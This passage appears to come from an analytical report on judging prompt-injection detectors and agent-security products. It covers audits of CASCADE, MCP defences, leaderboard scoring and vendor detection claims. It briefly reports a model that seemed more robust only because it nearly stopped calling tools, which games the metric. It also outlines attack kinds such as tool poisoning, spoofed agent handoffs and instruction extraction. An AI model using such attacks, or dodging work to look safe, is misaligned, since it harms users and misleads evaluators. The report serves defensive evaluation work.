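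Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş noticed the problem partly by accident, since only the repeated texts in the set revealed it. A tester could look for it deliberately by inserting the same few texts at several points in a run, or by rerunning the whole set in random order. This would be especially useful for detectors that follow a conversation between agents. They may have good reason to change a decision as the context changes, but they should not change it just because an unrelated test case came earlier.

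### Six defences without a common scale

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also surveyed six published defences for MCP and found that the defences' results could not be compared. Siameh, Addobea and Liu tested three controls on 15 servers. They claim in their abstract that exploit success fell by up to 94%, but the average reductions in their table are 37.2% for rate limits, 47.5% for prompt shielding and 51.3% for role-based access control.

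*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that calls a server's tools with invented data before the agent uses them, then monitors what the tools do. The defence stopped 95.3% of malicious servers, compared with 10.1% for undefended agents. It also flagged between 2.4% and 29.4% of benign servers on average, depending on the language model, although the abstract says it avoids such false positives.

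The benign sample also seems very small. Most of the published minimum and maximum rates are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests 17 benign servers. A run with no false alarms on 17 servers would be consistent with a true FPR of up to about 16%.

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2025) reports different kinds of false positive rate (FPR). Three models blocked 10%, 5% and 3% of benign tool calls, while the full set of defences had an FPR of 21.6%. One component, a language model that checks tool descriptions, has an FPR of 28.2% in one table and 18.8% in another, with the same block rate in both.

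The full defence also lowered task success from 93.5% to 78.4%. Task success and the FPR add up to 100% in every row of that table, so this drop is not separate evidence of the defence's downside. Both columns appear to report the same blocked tasks.

The remaining three papers are MCP Guardian, MINDGUARD and MCP-Guard. The figures for them and for Siameh and colleagues come from the CASCADE survey.

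| Defence | Test material | Main result | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siameh and colleagues' controls | 15 servers | Exploit success cut by 37% to 51% on average | Not reported |
| MCPShield | 76 malicious servers | 95.3% of malicious servers stopped | 2.4% to 29.4% of benign servers |
| MCP Guardian | One server | 3 to 4 milliseconds of delay | Not reported |
| MINDGUARD | Poisoned and clean tool calls | 91.2% recall at a strict threshold | 0.9% at that threshold, 38.9% at a permissive one |
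| Jamshidi and colleagues' full defence | Simulated tool calls | 72.2% of tool-poisoning attacks blocked | 21.6% of benign tool calls |
| MCP-Guard | 5,258 texts from a set of 70,448 | 96.0% accuracy for its trained text classifier | Not reported |

The main results cover exploits, servers, delays, tool calls and texts. Sorting them by percentage would not rank the defences, since stopping a server before use is a different task from classifying one text. Even MINDGUARD's own two FPRs differ by a factor of more than 40, only because of the threshold. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did not run any of the six defences on their own test set, and they do not claim that CASCADE is better.

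### A checklist of ten items

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used the audit to derive a reporting checklist for multi-stage detectors. Most of its items also make sense for a single classifier.

1. State how each outcome becomes "flagged" or "not flagged", and report how many texts received each outcome.
2. Report the share of traffic sent to a reviewer and the precision of outright denials alongside the FPR. These figures show how much work people must do and how often the program refuses legitimate requests without them.
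3. Break down the test set by origin. Separate scores for original and derived texts show whether templates account for a high average.
4. Test a baseline that reads only the marks left by construction, such as a wrapper or a source label. If it does well, a high score on the set is weak evidence that a detector understands attacks.
5. Link each derived text to its original and compare the decisions on both. This isolates the effect of the template.
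6. Find duplicates and overlaps with reference or training texts, then recompute the scores without them. As the nine-point gap shows, the tester should also compare similar kinds of text.
7. Check that each stage receives the right input and that configurations share the components they are supposed to share. The output guard failed the first of these checks, and the two rule engines failed the second.
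8. Say whether earlier requests can affect later decisions. If they can, describe the warm-up period and report what happens to repeated texts.
9. Release the decision for each record, with the threshold and the exact score to which the program applied it. Otherwise other researchers cannot test a different threshold.
10. Explain how the threshold was chosen and on which data.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that none of this requires new kinds of experiments. But the list has no item on base rates, so a paper could follow all ten items and still not report precision for traffic in which attacks are rare. The list also omits the sender and the assigned task, which a test on messages between agents would need.

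### What the authors withdrew

The first version of the CASCADE paper reported a recall of 61.05% and an FPR of 6.06% for the complete system. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran the code again, they found that these results came from the rule engine alone (the correct FPR is 6.05%). The first version also listed nine undetected attack types, but the recount gave 13.

They also withdrew a comparison with Jamshidi and colleagues. The first version described CASCADE's FPR as a major improvement on rates of 91% to 97%. Those percentages were the shares of benign tool calls that the other system had allowed, which an early version of its paper had printed under the wrong heading. Jamshidi and colleagues corrected the table, but only after the CASCADE paper had used the figures.

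Other withdrawn claims concerned the work's novelty. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had written that MCP-Guard ordered its stages differently from CASCADE and depended on outside services, although its experiments ran locally. They had also said that the field lacked tests of individual components, but four of the six surveyed papers report such tests in some form.

A later version still treated the separate rule engine as the first component of CASCADE and attributed the improvement in recall to adding the next stage. The latest version shows that CASCADE contains a different rule module, so comparing the two results does not isolate that stage's contribution. The headline counts are the same in both versions, but closer study of the individual decisions changed the interpretation.

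This history makes the audit more credible, because the team published findings that count against their own system. Outsiders can also use the released data to verify the counts, the copies and the wrapper effect. But the team chose what to investigate, and they traced some of the faults only through the records, not the code. Labels that nobody reread could still contain errors.

Removing the wrappers and copies gives a more realistic estimate, but the remaining texts are still not an independent test, because CASCADE's developers had access to them when they set its thresholds. To get new evidence, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose running other detectors on the same set, repeating the CASCADE run in a random order, and holding back whole groups of related texts. They give the comparison with other detectors the highest priority because the current study has none.

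## How to read a vendor's reported detection rate

When a vendor reports detecting 95% of attacks, the figure is normally recall on a test set the vendor chose. To interpret it, a buyer needs to know how many attacks the set contained, who wrote them, how many benign items the detector flagged, and what threshold it used. Many vendors leave out at least one of these.

### Claims about attacks between agents

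Cisco's *The Rise of Agent Networks* introduces A2A Scanner, an open-source tool that checks agents' definitions and monitors the messages they send one another. inter-agent-guard's *Quick start* describes a Python package that checks each message with rules, a trained classifier and a consistency test, and blocks messages without a valid signature. The guide's example sets the risk threshold at 0.85, but the guide gives no recall or false positive rate for that setting.

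Prediction Guard's *Red Teaming Agentic AI* covers communication between agents as one of several risks listed by OWASP, a software security foundation. The company built a vulnerable agent for each risk and attacked it with and without Prediction Guard's safeguards. The test measures attack success, so readers cannot calculate recall or the false positive rate from its results.

The figures for attacks between agents come from three sources. *AgentShield Benchmark*, an online leaderboard, compares seven security products on 537 tests. Of these, 35 involve attacks between agents, such as impersonating an orchestrator, and 20 involve false claims of authority, such as spoofed A2A handoffs. The slides for *Beyond Single-Model Injection* claim 84% detection of cascading attacks, which spread through a manipulated orchestrator. Unit 42 states that Amazon's Bedrock guardrail stopped all the attacks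 Unit 42 ran.

| Claim | Attacks | Who built the test | Benign items | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentShield Benchmark, attacks between agents: 40% to 100% detected | 35 | The benchmark's maintainer | 65 ordinary requests, in a separate category | Not given |
| AgentShield Benchmark, false authority: 25% to 100% detected | 20 | The benchmark's maintainer | The same 65 requests | Not given |
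| *Beyond Single-Model Injection*: 84% detected | Three attack types, number of attempts not given | The researchers | Not given | Not given |
| Unit 42: all stopped | 3 complete attacks | Unit 42 | None reported | Not given |

The 84% comes from a detector that learns the normal pattern of messages and flags departures from it. Such a detector is likely to flag unusual but legitimate messages too, so its false positive rate matters a great deal. The number of injection attempts also matters. If the detector caught 21 of 25, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 64% to 95%.

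Unit 42 developed three attacks with Amazon's guardrail off. They extracted an agent's instructions, extracted its tool descriptions, and opened a fraudulent refund ticket. When turned on, the guardrail stopped all three, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29%. Unit 42 had little reason to flatter the guardrail, since its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a competing product. But the researchers had no need to disguise the attacks from a guardrail that was off. They also typed the attacks into a chat window, where the guardrail could have stopped them before any agent wrote to another. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the guardrail screens messages between agents.

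### A leaderboard with 20 tests of false authority

The AgentShield Benchmark publishes percentages, but readers can calculate the counts from the size of each category. The table omits LLM Guard, which has no published result in these three categories.

| Product | Attacks between agents caught, of 35 | False authority caught, of 20 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 65 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
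| AgentGuard | 35 | 17 | 0 | 98.4 |
| deepset's classifier | 35 | 20 | 24 | 87.6 |
| StackOne Defender | 31 | 16 | 18 | 79.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 33 | 19 | 27 | 79.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 26 | 13 | 3 | 51.4 |
| ClawGuard | 14 | 5 | 0 | 38.9 |

The false-authority category has 20 tests, so each one changes the detection rate by five percentage points. AgentGuard detected 17 of the 20, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. Lakera Guard detected two more, but with so few tests, that difference is too small to show which tool is better in this category.

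The deepset classifier caught everything in both categories but blocked 37% of the legitimate requests. Similarly, in Mozilla.ai's comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, it had 100% recall but 64% precision on a test that used BIPIA's emails.

The 65 legitimate requests cover subjects such as medicine, law, history and cybersecurity, but the listed subjects don't include ordinary delegation between agents. The authority category appears to contain only false claims of authority. A detector that flagged every handoff, genuine or spoofed, would therefore score 100% on the spoofed ones without necessarily flagging any of the legitimate requests. The benchmark would need to include genuine handoffs to measure whether a product can tell real authority from false claims of it.

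The overall score also treats false alarms leniently. It is a weighted geometric mean of the category scores minus a penalty of 40 × FPR^1.3. The published totals fit this formula only if the legitimate requests count towards the penalty and not towards the mean. For the deepset classifier, that gives 98.6 − 10.95, or about 87.6. If the other categories contain only attacks, a program that instantly blocked every input would have a mean of 100 and a penalty of 40, for a score of 60. That would put it above ProtectAI v2, which blocked only three legitimate requests.

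### What commit-and-reveal testing can prove

The top product on the leaderboard belongs to the benchmark's maintainer. In a post on Hacker News, doronp disclosed this connection and invited readers to check the test cases and scoring code, which are open source. AgentGuard did not go through the standard open test path, however. It used a commit-and-reveal protocol, which lets a vendor keep its detector secret:

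1. The vendor commits to a hash of its model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the model changes.
2. An authority reveals a random seed, which selects the tests.
3. The vendor runs the tests on its own computers.
4. The vendor submits a signed bundle of results for verification.

The vendor commits to a model before it sees the seed, so it cannot choose one to suit the selected tests. A chain of hashes links the results, so a later edit to any of them would be detectable. The signature prevents anyone else from submitting results in the vendor's name.

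None of this proves that the committed model made the recorded decisions. The test cases are public, so a dishonest vendor could write down the right answers, add a few plausible errors and sign the bundle. The hashes and signature would still be valid. To rule this out, someone else would have to run the committed model, or the vendor would have to prove that its computers had run it.

The protocol also doesn't prevent training on the test cases. A vendor can tune its detector on all 537 public cases before committing to it, and selecting randomly from those cases doesn't prevent this. In AgentGuard's case, the seed may not have excluded any cases. Its score of 97.8% on jailbreaks is possible only if it ran all 45 tests in that category and passed 44.

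The scheme also depends on the authority being independent of the vendor. Someone who controls both could try several seeds and reveal the most favourable one. There is no sign that any of this happened with AgentGuard, but its score deserves less confidence than one that outsiders can reproduce.

### The datasets and decisions behind a headline

A classifier that screens agents' input is also called AgentShield. It seems unrelated to the benchmark, whose maintainer sells a different product and whose leaderboard does not include the classifier. *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* reports that the classifier's F1 was 0.956 on five of six public datasets and 0.921 on all six, which contain 5,972 texts.

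A small drop in F1, from 0.956 to 0.921, nearly doubles the number of errors for every 100 injections caught, from about nine to about 17. These errors include both misses and false alarms.

If both figures pool all the texts, they also constrain the result on the sixth dataset. A pooled F1 is a weighted average of the F1 on each dataset, where a dataset's weight is its value of 2TP + FP + FN. Let w be the sixth dataset's share of the total weight:

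0.921 = (1 − w) × 0.956 + w × F1₆

F1₆ is about 0.78 if w is one fifth and about 0.61 if w is one tenth, both far below the headline figure.

AgentShield separates the sixth dataset because it disagrees with the dataset's creators about whether a text that tells a model to adopt another persona counts as an attack. The disagreement is reasonable, since such texts are closer to jailbreaks than to injections. AgentShield published both figures, and a buyer who wants to stop such texts should use the lower one, while other buyers may prefer the higher. AgentShield says it has also released a list of every misclassified text.

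How a vendor defines a detection can matter more than the choice of data. *xaidr*, a Python package that scans A2A messages, prompts and tool calls, comes with a test set of 281 attacks through shell commands, and its results include three percentages that a vendor could call a detection rate. The default configuration blocked 165 attacks (59%). The package assigned a risk category to 267 (95%), but did not block all of those. When the developers added a policy that required human approval for all ten risk categories, it halted 265 attacks (94%), along with 5 of 38 ordinary administrative operations.

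The false positive rate for xaidr depends just as much on the test material. It blocked none of 74 harmless commands and one of 89 harmless passages, most of which quote commands. On a separate set of security writing, it blocked 30 of 38 harmless texts, including plain statements about where a system prompt is stored. The developers publish these failures and advise running the package in monitoring mode for agents that handle such writing. These tests don't measure its performance on messages between agents, which differ from shell commands and security documents.

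Vendors can also lead with their best categories. Aigis, an open-source filter, advertises 100% detection (76 of 76 attacks) in categories based on published papers. Overall, it caught 144 of 154, or 93.5%. If the 76 are part of the 154, it caught 68 of the other 78, or 87%. It flagged none of 26 benign inputs, which is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 11%.

### Radware's two 95% figures

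Even a figure on a well-known benchmark can be hard to interpret. Zelber's *How Effective Is Radware’s AI Agent Protection Against Indirect Prompt Injection?* reports a detection rate of 95.7% on AgentDojo and 95.4% on the Gauntlet, a set of attacks that the security company Radware wrote itself. It doesn't give the number of attacks, the false positive rate or the threshold for either figure, and refers readers to a technical report for the methodology.

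A percentage alone doesn't show how many attacks were tested. Catching 22 of 23 attacks and catching 602 of AgentDojo's original 629 cases both give a detection rate of 95.7%, but the 95% confidence interval is 78% to 99.9% in the first case and about 94% to 97% in the second. An unknown false positive rate is a bigger problem, because that rate largely determines precision when attacks are rare.

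AgentDojo's attacks come from outside researchers, so Radware could not shape them to suit its product. But the attacks are public and follow fixed templates, so a search for five strings found nearly all of them in the runs that Abbasi and colleagues used. Radware's score of 95.7% therefore does not show that its product does anything more sophisticated than a text search, although Radware may have used a different selection of attacks.

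The Gauntlet could be a harder test, since Zelber describes its attacks as novel, multi-step and partly hidden in images. Nobody outside Radware can tell from the score whether it is harder. Radware wrote both the attacks and the detector, so the attacks may be of kinds its developers had already thought to defend against.

It is also unclear what Radware counted. Zelber uses "detection rate" for each dataset but says that the product "blocked roughly 95%" of the attacks overall. If an attack counts as blocked whenever it fails, the figure includes attacks that the agent would have ignored anyway. That share can be large. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of AI models by the security company PromptArmor, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 7.6% of attempts. By that count, a security product that did nothing could be credited with blocking the other 92.4%.

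Vendors can avoid this problem by also reporting the attack success rate without the product. AgentShield cites Anthropic's test of its browser agent, in which adaptive attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. That is good evidence that the safeguards work on that agent. But if a detector were the only safeguard, its recall could be anywhere from 31% to 99.5%.

A product can also reduce attacks by preventing the agent from working. *your prompt injection defense metric might be lying to you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a training method that seemed to improve one model's resistance by 82 percentage points, but the model had almost stopped using tools. On 89 prompts without injections, it made one tool call, down from 65 before training.

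### Thousands of attacks, but how many kinds?

Some vendors support their claims with the number of attacks they have collected. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a contest in which hundreds of participants submitted nearly 330,000 prompts to try to make a chatbot reveal secret phrases in one of three virtual rooms. The collection may contain many ways of getting a secret out of a chatbot, but it provides little information about attacks that make an email agent send a file.

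Attacks with different goals can use the same technique. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorted 1,433 successful attacks from a competition into clusters. A meaningful share used the same approach in unrelated fields. For example, a false claim of executive approval that worked on an expenses agent closely resembled one that inflated an industrial order.

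*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more successful attacks make better training material. It used two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn to write injections by trial and error. Both attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

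They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. Each copy faced three kinds of attack it had not seen in training, on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The most successful kind hijacked the copy trained on 7,132 attacks in 47.5% of the tasks and the copy trained on 4,282 attacks in 27.5%.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that this difference is 19 tasks to 11. If the two copies were equally robust and the tasks independent, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, but none of those differences exceeded two tasks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help than that it does harm.

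Repetition is a plausible explanation. Once a program finds a technique that works, it can earn more rewards by rewording it for each new task. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the program could satisfy its variety incentives by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

He and colleagues measured the variety of attacks by the techniques they used. They had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring components. Another model rated how fully those components explained attacks from a separate collection, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 as it produced more attacks against Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. The team's own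 program, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use new techniques, reached about 0.60. According to Help Net Security, the team has not compared the ratings with human judgement.

The study is about training, but repetition also makes a detection test look larger than it is, as it did in the CASCADE set. A buyer should ask how many techniques the test covers and what the recall is for each.

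Testing against a fixed list also tends to understate the risk, because attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than prepared attacks. Help Net Security reports that prepared attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against two small models hardened with PIPETTE. Adaptive attackers succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks across three models. He and colleagues chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks worked on them before any hardening, which may explain part of the gap. A vendor's page should still state whether its rate comes from prepared or adaptive attacks.

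### When a private or narrow test makes sense

Vendors sometimes have good reasons not to publish a test set. The most realistic test material available is often messages between a customer's agents, which may contain personal data, contracts or passwords. Publishing a test set also lets competitors train on it, as PIGuard's developers did with most of InjecAgent's attacks. A secret set such as the Gauntlet can stay useful for longer.

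A vendor can keep its test texts secret and still publish how many there were, where they came from, how it labelled them and which threshold it used. It can also let an outside tester run the detector on the private set or on a set that the tester keeps secret. None of this requires the vendor to reveal a customer's messages.

Narrow tests can be appropriate too. Taktile (2026) had its own underwriting and security experts write 53 injection cases for a benchmark called PIBench, then tested a defence that marks untrusted content for the model. With the defence, models resisted an average of 97.7% of attacks, up from 93.2%, with no false positives in 400 benign evaluations. For a company that uses agents in underwriting, 53 cases written by people who know the work may be more informative than thousands of general prompts. The result would be much less relevant to an agent that writes code.

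A narrow test is misleading when the vendor describes the product more broadly than the test supports. For example, a filter that performs well in a test on insurance documents should be sold as a filter for those documents.

### A procedure for reading one claim

A buyer can check much of a vendor's claim with simple arithmetic. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, which screens what an agent stores in memory, is a good example because its test is small and its results are clear. It is also relevant to communication between agents, since they can pass text to one another through shared memory. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports 92.5% recall and 100% precision on 40 attacks and 15 benign samples.

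1. Recover the counts. A recall of 92.5% means that the guard caught 37 of 40 attacks. A precision of 100% means that it flagged none of the 15 benign samples.

2. Compute an interval. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 80% to 98%. The FPR could be as high as 18%. Both ranges would be wider if the samples were variants of a few templates.

3. Recompute precision at the buyer's own base rate. Suppose the buyer expects one attack per 1,000 entries. With a recall of 92.5%, precision would be 100% if the FPR were really zero and 0.5% if it were 18%. The published precision is therefore almost no guide to how many of the buyer's alerts would be real.

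4. Check the overlap and the negatives. The buyer should ask whether the developers wrote or adjusted the guard's rules with these 40 attacks in view. The guard also looks for leaked secrets, changes to protected entries and unusual sizes, and the attacks fall into four categories, so perhaps only about ten of them are prompt injections. The 15 benign samples should include texts that are easy to mistake for attacks, such as an orchestrator's standing instructions to another agent. Finally, the guard can allow, redact, quarantine or block an entry, so the buyer needs to know which of these counted as a detection.

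5. Run the detector on the buyer's own benign messages. It should only record its decisions at this stage, without blocking anything, and someone should check the flagged messages in case some are real attacks.

If the buyer collects 3,000 harmless entries from different tasks and the guard flags six, the false positive rate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%. If recall on the buyer's attacks is also 92.5%, precision at one attack per 1,000 entries is about 32%, but it could be anywhere from 17% to 56% given the uncertainty in the false positive rate alone. With 10,000 entries a day, the guard would catch about nine of the ten attacks and raise about 20 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on who reviews the alarms and what happens to the agents' work in the meantime.
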